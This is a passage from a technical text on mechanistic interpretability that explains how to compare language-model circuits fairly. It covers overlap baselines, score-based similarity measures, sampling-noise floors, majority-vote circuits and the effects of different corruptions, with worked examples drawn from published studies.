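The uniform baseline assumes that every edge is equally likely to be in a circuit, but discovery methods select certain edges more often whatever the task. An overlap above this baseline may therefore show only that both circuits come from the same model. For example, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block was essential for high faithfulness in several of the circuits that Hanna and colleagues examined. They found Jaccard indices between 0.05 and 0.15 for the edges of most pairs of tasks in GPT-2 small. Two random circuits of 300 edges would have an index of 0.005, so these overlaps are roughly 10 to 30 times the level expected by chance,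 even for tasks as different as gender bias and naming a capital's country.

A stricter baseline keeps the number of edges that each circuit has in each layer and of each type, and randomises only which edges these are. If group g has N_g edges in the graph, of which a_g are in A and b_g in B, then

expected shared edges = Σ a_g b_g / N_g, summed over all groups.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 edges leave attention heads in the later layers, and that this group includes 40 of A's edges and 80 of B's. The overlap expected by chance is then 40 × 80 / 200 = 16 edges in this group, plus 10 × 20 / 800 = 0.25 elsewhere. The 40 shared edges are about 2.5 times this chance level, down from 8 times.

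In real models, the correction can remove almost the whole effect. Li and Subramani compared circuits made from the top 10% of components. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for any two tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.62 to 1.00 under EAP-IG, and those for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. The uniform baseline for circuits of this size is 0.05. But for a single IOI prompt in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG typically selects most of the MLP blocks and hardly any heads, and two random circuits with that make-up would have an index of about 0.63. The lowest overlaps are thus no higher than one would expect from two random circuits that both contain most of the MLP blocks, though the compared circuits pool many prompts, so their make-up may differ somewhat.

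For neuron circuits, the indices were at most 0.19, except between two closely related sets of science questions, where they ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Neuron circuits contain so few of the model's neurons that we would expect almost no overlap by chance, so an index of 0.19 between them could be better evidence of sharing than 0.62 between component circuits.

Base rates matter for condition-specific edges as well. In the five models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, 75–93% of the band-specific edges involve attention. This does not by itself show that the models adapt to word frequency mainly in attention, because 91% of all edges in their graph for Pythia-160m run into attention heads, and a random selection of those edges would have given a similar share.

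Component overlap is harder to interpret when the components come from a list of edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) takes the top 200 edges for tasks in which a model rates texts, and compares both the edges and the components they connect. In Gemma 3 12B, any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. Whether this is high depends on how many components 200 edges would reach by chance. In GPT-2 small, 200 random edges would touch around 92% of the 156 components, and two such sets would have a component-level Jaccard index of about 0.85. This overlap would be lower in a larger model. Real circuits concentrate their edges on fewer components than random sets do, so a fair baseline has to match the number of components as well as edges.

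Matching can also be too fine. If two tasks both depend on the same few heads in layer 9, matching the baseline by layer raises the expected overlap and hides part of that finding. With groups of one edge each, the expected overlap would equal the observed overlap for any pair of circuits. Matching by layer is therefore appropriate for testing whether two tasks use the same edges within a region of the model, but not for testing whether they use the same region.

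In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to a random baseline weighted by score.

### What else makes circuits overlap

Even a well-chosen baseline does not show how much two circuits should overlap if the model performs the same function in both tasks. Csordás and colleagues investigated this by training small networks, freezing the weights, and then learning an on/off mask over all the weights for one task at a time, with a penalty for each weight kept. The remaining weights were the ones the network needed for that task.

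In one experiment, networks learned to add and to multiply two-digit numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The overall Jaccard index was low, partly because multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the index could not have exceeded roughly 0.26.

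In a second experiment, the networks added two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. The masks for the two sums had few weights in common, even though the operation was the same. When Csordás and colleagues removed every weight that the first sum needed, a feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but was still 94% on the second. They conclude that overlap depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

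Circuits can also overlap because the network runs short of free weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. Each task kept its own weights but could reuse those of earlier tasks. The tasks shared few weights until a layer was full, and sharing began in the small output layer.

A network can use different weights for tasks governed by the same rules. When Csordás and colleagues trained masks on some combinations of simple commands, the weights the masks kept did poorly on other combinations, although the full network had learned them all. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered almost exclusively for one class. Because they did not know how much sharing to expect, they mostly avoided drawing conclusions from the amount of overlap and relied instead on how much accuracy fell when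 they removed weights.

### Comparing scores instead of lists

Set measures require a cut-off, and small differences in score near the cut-off can change which edges are included. Ties make this worse. Sheng and Fu compared the ten top-ranked attention heads of their two models and found high overlap when they broke ties with a fixed rule. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply, although the models and the extracted graphs were the same. In an extreme case, where 100 heads tie for ten places in both models and the software always takes the first ten in its list, the two circuits will match perfectly. With random choices they would share one head on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.05.

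Comparing the scores of all edges avoids the cut-off. A popular choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which for N edges without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_e² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d_e is the difference between edge e's ranks in the two conditions. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

Rank correlation has the drawback of counting all edges equally, although in most graphs nearly all of them have scores close to zero. In the earlier graph of 1,000 edges, only the top 50 might matter for each task. If both tasks have the same top 50 in the same order, but the other 950 edges have tiny scores that are pure noise, the rank correlation is about 0.14. If the tasks instead have entirely different top 50s, each set ranks last for the other task, and the remaining 900 edges happen to keep the same order, the correlation is 0.46. It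 is higher in the second case even though the two tasks depend on completely different edges.

Unimportant edges can easily rank in a similar order across tasks. Attribution scores grow with the change in activation, so an edge from a component with large outputs may rank above one from a component with small outputs in every task, even if neither edge has a noticeable effect.

Hanna and colleagues compared the scores from EAP and EAP-IG with those from direct activation patching. EAP was closer to direct patching by Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of edges appear in the same order. But EAP-IG was closer on every task by Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, with values above 0.8. They considered the rank correlation misleading because most edges are almost irrelevant to the circuit.

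Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness, since a few large scores can determine the result. If one edge scores 100 in both conditions and the other 999 have unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.91. Restricting either correlation to edges in at least one of the circuits removes the long tail, but it also lowers the result, because any edge in only one circuit has, by construction, a high score in one condition and a lower one in the other.

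Weighted Jaccard keeps the logic of the ordinary index but lets important edges count for more:

J_w = Σ min(a_e, b_e) / Σ max(a_e, b_e),

where a_e and b_e are the absolute scores of edge e, scaled so that each condition's scores add up to 1. If every score is simply 1 or 0, without the scaling, this is the ordinary Jaccard index. Suppose the 40 edges that A and B share carry 95% of A's total score and 90% of B's, spread evenly, and the edges outside each circuit score zero. Then J_w is 0.90/1.10, or 0.82. If the shared edges carry only 20% in each circuit, J_w is 0.20/1.80, or 0.11. The unweighted index is 0.36 both times.

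Weighted Jaccard can also mislead. Because it uses absolute scores, it does not distinguish an edge that helps in one task from an edge that hurts in the other. Thousands of tiny scores can add up to a large share of the total, and a single edge with a very large score can hide differences in the scores of the other edges. Hanna and colleagues suggest a graph edit distance that weights each edge by its score, and encourage researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits so that others can compute such measures.

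A third option is to compare rankings from the top down. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap of the top n edges for every n up to 400:

overlap at depth n = |X[:n] ∩ Y[:n]| / n,

where X[:n] is the set of the first n edges in ranking X. By this measure EAP-IG agreed with direct patching better than EAP did, but in general only among the first 50 or so edges. The resulting curve shows where two rankings part ways, which a single correlation cannot do. By chance, the overlap at depth n is n/N.

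Rank-biased overlap condenses such a curve into one number from 0 to 1:

RBO = (1 − r) Σ r^(n−1) × (overlap at depth n), for n = 1, 2, …,

where r lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights fall. With r = 0.9, the first ten depths supply 65% of the weight, which suits a comparison of attention heads but would neglect most of a circuit with several hundred edges. With r = 0.99, the first 100 depths supply about 63%. Since r decides how much of the ranking counts, it brings back a soft version of the cut-off, and a researcher should report results for more than one value.

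### Sun's circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used score similarity to ask whether a model handles different parts of one task in the same way. A task, in his definition, is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs x and correct outputs y. A partition S divides these pairs into subtasks, for example by the number of digits in an addition problem. For each subtask s, the "soft circuit" assigns every edge the average change in a performance measure L when that edge is ablated:

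c_s(e) = E[L(M without e, on x; y) − L(M on x; y)].

A function K measures the similarity of two soft circuits. Sun uses Spearman's ρ over all edges. Given a collection 𝒫 of partitions, a model is ε-circuit stable if

inf over S in 𝒫 of E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε,

where s and s′ are two subtasks drawn independently from S according to how often they occur. In words, the average similarity between subtasks has to exceed ε even for the partition with the lowest average. Rare subtasks have little influence. The two draws can also pick the same subtask, whose similarity with itself is 1. With five equally common subtasks and an average ρ of 0.5 between different ones, the expectation is therefore 0.6.

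Two individual subtasks are "α-equivalent" if K(c_s, c_s′) ≥ α. Despite its name, this relation is not transitive, so one subtask may be α-equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, without the first and third being α-equivalent.

Sun first tested addition in Gemma 2 2B, using EAP-IG to estimate the soft circuits. Each number had one to eight digits, giving 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. At α = 0.6 the subtasks fell into about five clusters, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, and swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20%. Within clusters, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. Exponential curves fitted this decline with an R² above 0.99, although that is less striking because the curves had three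 free parameters and only eight lengths to fit.

Sun infers from the separate clusters that the model does not use the fact that a + b equals b + a. The difference in accuracy supports this inference, but the soft circuits alone would not. In the double-addition experiment of Csordás and colleagues, networks performed the same operation almost perfectly with largely separate weights, because the numbers arrived in different places. Sun also found that all 64 subtasks form a single cluster at α = 0.4, and takes this as a sign that they share a set of important components. That may be right, but correlations of this size can also come from how edges that hardly matter are ranked.

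Sun's second test used Boolean expressions and the model Phi-1.5. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, so the model should use the same circuit for both forms. The soft circuits differed significantly, and parentheses reduced accuracy by 40%. In expressions with "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer, so the circuits should differ. Sun found that they did, and accuracy was steadier. He concludes that the right amount of stability depends on the task. This limits how well the measure can predict generalisation by itself, because the soft circuits differed in both cases and he needed knowledge of logic to tell which difference was a problem.

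The third test examined chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Sun divided true-or-false sports statements into five random groups and measured how similar the soft circuits were between groups. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and made the soft circuits significantly more similar. As Sun points out, random groups are not real subtasks, so this experiment measures how much the scores vary from sample to sample. Longer answers might reduce that variation simply by providing more tokens for measuring each edge's effect.

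Sun acknowledges that two soft circuits can differ even when they carry out the same algorithm. He considers this a strength of the definition, because a model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, and learning theory gives weaker guarantees of generalisation for models with longer descriptions. By this argument, low stability is a reason to expect worse generalisation even if the algorithms are the same.

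## Telling real differences from sampling noise and rewording

Discovery methods estimate each edge's score from a sample of prompts, so a second sample will usually give a somewhat different circuit. When two circuits come from different conditions, both the change of condition and sampling noise contribute to the difference. Suppose a task's circuits under two wordings have a Jaccard index of 0.5. This is evidence that the wording matters only if two samples of the same wording would typically give a higher index.

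### The within/between test

To separate the two influences, a researcher can repeat the discovery within each condition. This means drawing two fresh samples of prompts from condition A and two from condition B, all of the same size, and running the same method with the same settings on each. The resulting circuits A1, A2, B1 and B2 give

gap = [J(A1, A2) + J(B1, B2)] / 2 − [J(A1, B1) + J(A1, B2) + J(A2, B1) + J(A2, B2)] / 4.

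The first average is the within-condition overlap, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the between-condition overlap. The noise floor is the difference between circuits when only the sample changes, which here is 1 minus the within-condition overlap. If the condition has no effect on discovery, all six pairs have the same expected overlap, so the expected gap is zero.

The gap also varies from sample to sample, so the researcher should repeat the whole procedure several times. The numbers below are invented. They show a task in two wordings, with six repetitions that each use new samples.

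| Repetition | Within A | Within B | Between (mean of four) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

A bootstrap puts an interval on the mean gap. The software draws six of the six gaps at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from about 0.05 to 0.11. Since the interval excludes zero, the wording does seem to affect which edges the method finds, but the effect is small. A researcher who saw only the between-condition overlap of 0.53 might have concluded that rewording changes much of the circuit, although two samples of the same wording agree only to about 0.61. (Six repetitions are few, and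 bootstrap intervals from so few tend to be too narrow.)

The bootstrap should resample whole repetitions, because pairs that share a circuit are not independent. In each repetition, one odd sample affects three of the six pairs. If there are too few prompts for fresh samples, the researcher can split each condition's prompts into random halves instead. If they bootstrap the prompts before splitting them, they have to keep all copies of a prompt in the same half, since copies in both halves would inflate the within-condition overlap.

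A positive gap does not always mean that the conditions use different edges. Suppose discovery under A always returns the same 100 edges, while discovery under B returns a random 50 of those edges plus 50 others that never recur. The overlap is 1 within A, about 0.14 within B and 0.33 between them, which gives a gap of 0.24 even though B has no reliable edges of its own. The two within-condition overlaps should therefore be reported separately. A gap near zero can also mislead. If repeats of the same condition overlap by only 0.2, the between-condition overlap can't be much lower, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

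### How much circuits vary within one task

The most detailed measurements of this noise come from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. The researchers ran EAP-IG on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. They varied the data in three ways. They bootstrapped it by drawing 100 datasets with replacement from one original dataset and repeating the whole discovery on each. They also generated new datasets from the same source. Finally, they paraphrased the IOI and Greater-Than prompts, but not the agreement prompts, which are too simple.

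The table gives the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New samples | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
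| IOI, Llama | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Mean of the first five rows | 0.43 (0.38) | 0.75 (0.16) | 0.80 (0.15) |

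The published averages are 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new samples and 0.80 for paraphrases, but the paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task. The bottom row uses only the cases that all three columns share.

The researchers infer that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but somewhat more robust to shifts in the prompts. However, a bootstrap resample is supposed to imitate a fresh sample of the same size, so the bootstrap and new-sample columns should be close, and they are far apart. For IOI in the base Llama model, the circuit error also falls from 0.66 to 0.15, which a change of sampling scheme alone would hardly explain. The datasets probably differed in some other way, perhaps in size. If so, the bootstrap column is the wrong noise floor for the paraphrases, and the new samples are a fairer comparison. They give a gap of 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, so on average rewording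 changed the circuits no more than fresh data did. Individual cases vary a good deal, though. On Greater-Than, the paraphrase circuits agreed less than the new-sample circuits in the base model and much more in the instruction-tuned one.

High overlap also doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Agreement circuits in the Llama models were fairly stable, but their predictions differed from the full model's on about three quarters of inputs. The agreement circuits in GPT-2 small were perfectly stable, but this is less impressive because the circuit has only one edge under the default settings.

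To see where the instability starts, the researchers measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by direct patching, one prompt at a time, on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half of an edge's mean effect. With EAP scores, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a negligible one, but not to rank two edges whose scores differ by 2%. When many edges score close to the cut-off, deciding which to include depends on many such comparisons.

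The researchers also kept the data fixed and varied the settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of patching, and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest index was 0.09 on Greater-Than, 0.07 on IOI and 0.53 on agreement. Even so, five of the seven Greater-Than circuits had the same circuit error of 0.20.

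The index is volatile because these circuits are very small. The IOI circuits in this comparison have 3 to 12 edges, and swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75. Differences in circuit size also cause some of the low values. For IOI in the base Llama model, one setting selected 448 edges, while the median circuit has 7. The index was 0.016, the highest value possible at these sizes, so the larger circuit contains all seven edges.

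The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only the single-edge circuit passes among the eight cases in the table. A fixed threshold also treats circuits of different sizes unequally. A circuit of seven edges would have to come out identical in most runs to reach 0.8, while two circuits of 900 edges could each have 100 edges the other lacks and still reach it.

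### Reducing the noise

The noise floor depends on the discovery method as well as on the model, so a better method might lower it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input in K equal steps from corrupted to clean and computes a gradient at each step. Writing a_k for an activation at step k and g_k for the gradient of the task score with respect to it, the two scores are

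EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_(k+1) − a_k),

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation moved evenly along the path. CEAP weights each gradient by the distance the activation actually moves in that step.

For example, suppose the task score rises by one unit for each unit of activation up to 1, then stays flat. The activation takes the values 0, 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2 over four steps, so the score rises by 1 in total. Only the first of the four gradients is non-zero. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 2 by the average gradient of 0.25 and gets 0.5, while CEAP multiplies the first movement of 1 by its gradient of 1 and gets the correct value of 1. If another edge moves evenly and raises the score by 0.8, EAP-IG ranks it above the first edge and CEAP ranks it below.

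Wu and colleagues prove that if the score is a sum of separate branches, one for each edge, CEAP always ranks edges by the size of their true effect, while EAP-IG does not always do so. Real networks combine their parts in more complicated ways, and a correct ranking on each sample would not ensure that different samples agree, so Wu and colleagues also tested stability directly. For each task they took about 10,000 prompts, drew four subsamples of 1,000, ran discovery on each and computed the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template and at a range of circuit sizes, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models.

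Wu and colleagues found that CEAP's overlap was higher than or on par with EAP-IG's. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful, so any higher overlap did not come from repeatedly choosing irrelevant edges. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five Hanna and colleagues chose, so it is unlikely that EAP-IG did worse only because its path was too coarse. However, the experiment has only four samples per case, and the six indices are not independent.

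### Rewording the prompts

Wu and colleagues then compared templates by finding a CEAP circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates. They chose a circuit size at which the circuits were reasonably faithful on average. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. This result is much clearer than a low overlap between two averaged circuits, because the high overlap within groups rules out noise as the main cause. They report that templates also affected the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and that the same was true in Pythia-160M.

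But the agreement templates differ in more than wording. In a prompt like "The authors that the editor", the last word determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "The author from the cities", the model has to carry the number of "author" past a plural noun. An attention head has to move information between tokens in the second prompt but hardly at all in the first. Different circuits for such prompts might therefore reflect different required computations, and a fairer test of rewording would keep the deciding word in the same position. The corrupted prompts also change with the template, because they alter whichever noun decides the verb.

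Wu and colleagues also tested whether models with sparse weights (trained so that most of their weights are zero) use one circuit for more templates. As sparsity increased, circuits for different templates of a coding task overlapped more. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, and by a similar amount for one of the two coding tasks. Overlap may have risen simply because the circuits had fewer weights to draw from. Without the comparison across tasks, the result would have looked like evidence that sparsity merges the templates' circuits.

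Franco and colleagues also found that IOI circuits varied systematically with the template. They sort prompts into families with similar circuits and propose one representative circuit for each family. Researchers can then compare families instead of tasks. They can also test the effect of wording on new data, since a new prompt from a known family should produce a circuit close to the representative one.

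*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* covers a wider range of changes, with 32 variants of four tasks. The variants change the sentence pattern, the number of people or objects, or the vocabulary, as when "Mary" and "John" become "Person X" and "Person Y". The mean Jaccard indices of 0.30 to 0.66 mentioned earlier come from these variants and depend on the task, model and type of change. For comparison, circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's data have an index of 0.58, and random circuits of the same size have an index of 0.026.

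Many of the variants no longer look very different when their overlaps are compared with 0.58, the overlap between circuits found on two halves of one variant's prompts. In the entity-binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. Changing the number of boxes gave mean overlaps of 0.61 and 0.66 in two models, both above 0.58. Replacing names with letters in IOI gave overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.39, well below 0.58. The comparison is approximate because noise probably differs between tasks and each half has fewer prompts than the full samples used for the variants. With full samples, circuits for the same variant would probably overlap by more than 0.58.

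The researchers also ran each variant's circuit on the other variants. Writing f(C_i, D_j) for the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on variant j's test prompts, the shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

To decide whether a shortfall is larger than noise, they resampled each variant's 200 test prompts twice, computed the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on both resamples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of the absolute difference between the two faithfulness scores is that variant's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056, but floors ranged from 0.013 for an arithmetic variant to 0.219 for an entity-binding one.

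Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For example, on prompts with eight boxes, Qwen2.5 7B's circuit for questions about the first box reached a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit did transfer to questions about the first. Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions were IOI variants, and three of those four were the change from names to letters, one in each model.

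This noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, because the circuits stay fixed. A second discovery run on fresh prompts from the same variant would give another circuit, which might also score lower than the first circuit on the first circuit's test set. The 86 one-way results are therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they appear to be when compared with this floor. Running two circuits for the same variant on each other's test prompts would give a better floor. The test also ignores overshooting. On questions about the first box, a circuit from another variant scored 1.35 and the variant's own circuit scored 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer, even though 1.35 is further than 0.80 from the full model's behaviour.

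Edge overlap was a poor guide to whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap index was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had an index of only 0.36, yet each performed as well on the other task's prompts as that task's own circuit did.

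Nainani and colleagues (2024) had already tested the published IOI circuit on altered prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In some of these prompts both names occur more than once, so an algorithm that rules out the repeated name should fail. They found that GPT-2 small reused all of the circuit's components and only added some input edges. The newer experiments fit this finding reasonably well. When an extra sentence repeated the indirect object's name, the ordinary IOI circuit in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness of 0.61, versus 0.56 for the circuit found on those prompts. Rewording a prompt can therefore change which edges are found without making the old circuit useless.

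Image classifiers show a similar mixture of noise and real differences. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For each class, such as a breed of dog, they used 128 images and made corrupted versions by cutting out the object and filling the gap with plausible background. Circuits for the same class from different samples had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. Circuits for related classes overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones. For example, the Pembroke corgi circuit shared more with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit.

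Circuits for two breeds of corgi could plausibly agree as well as circuits from two samples of one breed, so only a comparison of agreement within and between breeds would show whether the circuits really differ. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation within a class as genuine redundancy, with several overlapping subgraphs able to do the same work, and suggest treating circuit discovery as producing a distribution over plausible circuits. They may be right, but overlap would also be imperfect if borderline edges passed the threshold in one sample and missed it in another.

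### Keeping the parts that recur

If single runs are noisy, one can define a circuit by what recurs across them. For R runs of the discovery under one condition, the inclusion frequency of edge e is

π(e) = (1/R) Σ 1[e ∈ C_r], for r = 1, …, R,

and the majority-vote circuit contains every edge with π(e) > 1/2. It is a noise-robust circuit in the sense that each of its parts turns up in most runs. The rule resembles the consensus that Li and Subramani form across single prompts, but here each vote comes from a whole sample.

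Voting across runs can greatly reduce the effect of chance. Suppose an edge has a 70% probability of appearing in any one run. Two single runs would both include it only 49% of the time. A majority vote over 25 independent runs would include it about 98% of the time, so two such votes would both include it about 97% of the time. The same vote would include an edge with a 30% probability only about 2% of the time. An edge at exactly 50% still has an even chance of being included, however many runs there are.

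This works as described only if the runs are independent. Bootstrap resamples all come from one dataset, so if that dataset happens to favour an edge, most resamples will favour it too. The vote then gives a stable description of that dataset, but another dataset might give a different result.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports 330 Greater-Than circuits for GPT-2 small. A vote that keeps edges found in at least half of these circuits would keep only 44 of the 464 edges found at least once. The edge from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output appears in 92% of the circuits, and the edge from head 9.9 to the output in 84%, but 18 of the 44 edges appear in only 50% to 55%. With 330 independent runs, a frequency near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so many of the 18 could drop out in a repetition. The frequencies also depend on which settings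 the researchers included, because the runs differ in their settings. If half the runs had used one scoring method, the edges that method tends to select would have dominated the vote.

A majority vote can leave out parts that the model needs. If three edges are interchangeable and each run picks one at random, each edge appears in about a third of the circuits, so the majority-vote circuit includes none of them even though every individual circuit has a working route. Voting can also break a path by keeping an edge but dropping the one that feeds it. Researchers therefore have to measure the faithfulness of the majority-vote circuit itself, because it can be unfaithful even when the individual circuits are faithful. Voting also easily drops edges that matter only for an uncommon type of prompt, even if they have a large effect on those prompts, and it doesn't remove errors that a method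 makes on every run.

Frequencies also help identify which edges are responsible for a gap between two conditions. An edge that appears in 18 of 20 runs under one wording and 6 of 20 under another is a good candidate. However, testing 464 edges at the 5% level would produce about 23 false positives by chance if the wording had no effect, so the researcher needs a stricter threshold or a second set of runs to confirm the candidates.

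### Is a task with several circuits one task?

Researchers disagree about what it means for a task when the within/between test shows that two of its templates have different circuits. Wu and colleagues informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person can solve with a single algorithm. By that standard, subject–verb agreement is one task, and a model with different circuits for different templates has redundant algorithms. They consider this a shortcoming of the model, since a more intelligent system would compress its data better. They also think a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every template.

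This matters for people who want to change a model's behaviour by intervening on a circuit. For example, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit found on one prompt in order to encourage plural verbs, but the same intervention encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

They may be too pessimistic about complete circuits, since an unlimited number of templates could share a limited number of circuits. Their agreement prompts follow 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, and the circuits in GPT-2 small formed only two groups. If new templates keep falling into known groups, a small set of circuits could cover most of the task, which is roughly what Franco and colleagues hope for with their prompt families.

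An alternative is to let the model define the task. Wu and colleagues suggest calling a set of prompts a task if the prompts engage the same circuit. Similarly, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping prompts by mechanism before running discovery on each group. One argument for this is that ordinary discovery gives no warning when a dataset combines different mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for arithmetic had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two had 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. Anyone who saw only these last two figures might have taken the mixture for one task with one mechanism. (This does not happen every time. With plain EAP, the circuit for the same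 mixture had 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding.)

The researchers formed the groups by clustering prompts according to which edges had high scores. The clusters largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because their automatic criterion produced too many clusters on these datasets. So the clustering can help sort prompts into a given number of groups, but it does not establish how many mechanisms there are.

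Defining tasks by circuits also requires a rule for when two circuits count as the same, and there may be no obvious one. In Qwen2.5 7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list of eight boxes had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.58 for two halves of one variant. The index fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. If circuits count as the same when they overlap at least as much as the two halves did, each position belongs to the same task as its neighbour, but the first and eighth are different tasks. Any boundary between them would be the researcher's choice, as the original task label was.

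## Comparing circuits found with different corruptions

Corrupting the same clean prompts in different ways can produce different circuits for the same task. Patching detects a component only if its activation differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so the circuit contains the components that carry the information the corruption removed. It omits components that do the same thing in both runs, even if the model needs them for the task.

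In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher might change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts should end with a name, so a component that detects that a name comes next has almost the same activation in both runs, and patching it has little effect. The resulting circuit covers only how the model selects which of the two people to name. Setting activations to zero instead also removes information about grammar and position, so a circuit found this way has to include the components that supply that information.

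Adding random noise to a name's embedding hides which name it was, but it may also hide that the word was a name. In GPT-2, the noise can also obscure the word's position, because the model adds a position vector to the word's vector.

| Corruption | Information it removes | Effect on the circuit found |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Which name occurs twice | Reveals how the model chooses between the names; misses parts that only register that some name is repeated |
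| Second "John" becomes "Sally" | The repetition itself | Also reveals parts that detect a repetition; misses parts that predict a name of any kind |
| First "Mary" and "John" become "Anna" and "Tom" | Who the first two people are, and the repetition | Reveals heads that copy names to the output; can miss heads that choose between names |
| Noise on the second "John" | The name, and perhaps that it is a name and where it stands | Mixes the choice of name with the recognition of a word |
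| Zeros in place of activations | Everything the ablated parts wrote | Mixes the choice of name with grammar and position |

### Random noise or another word

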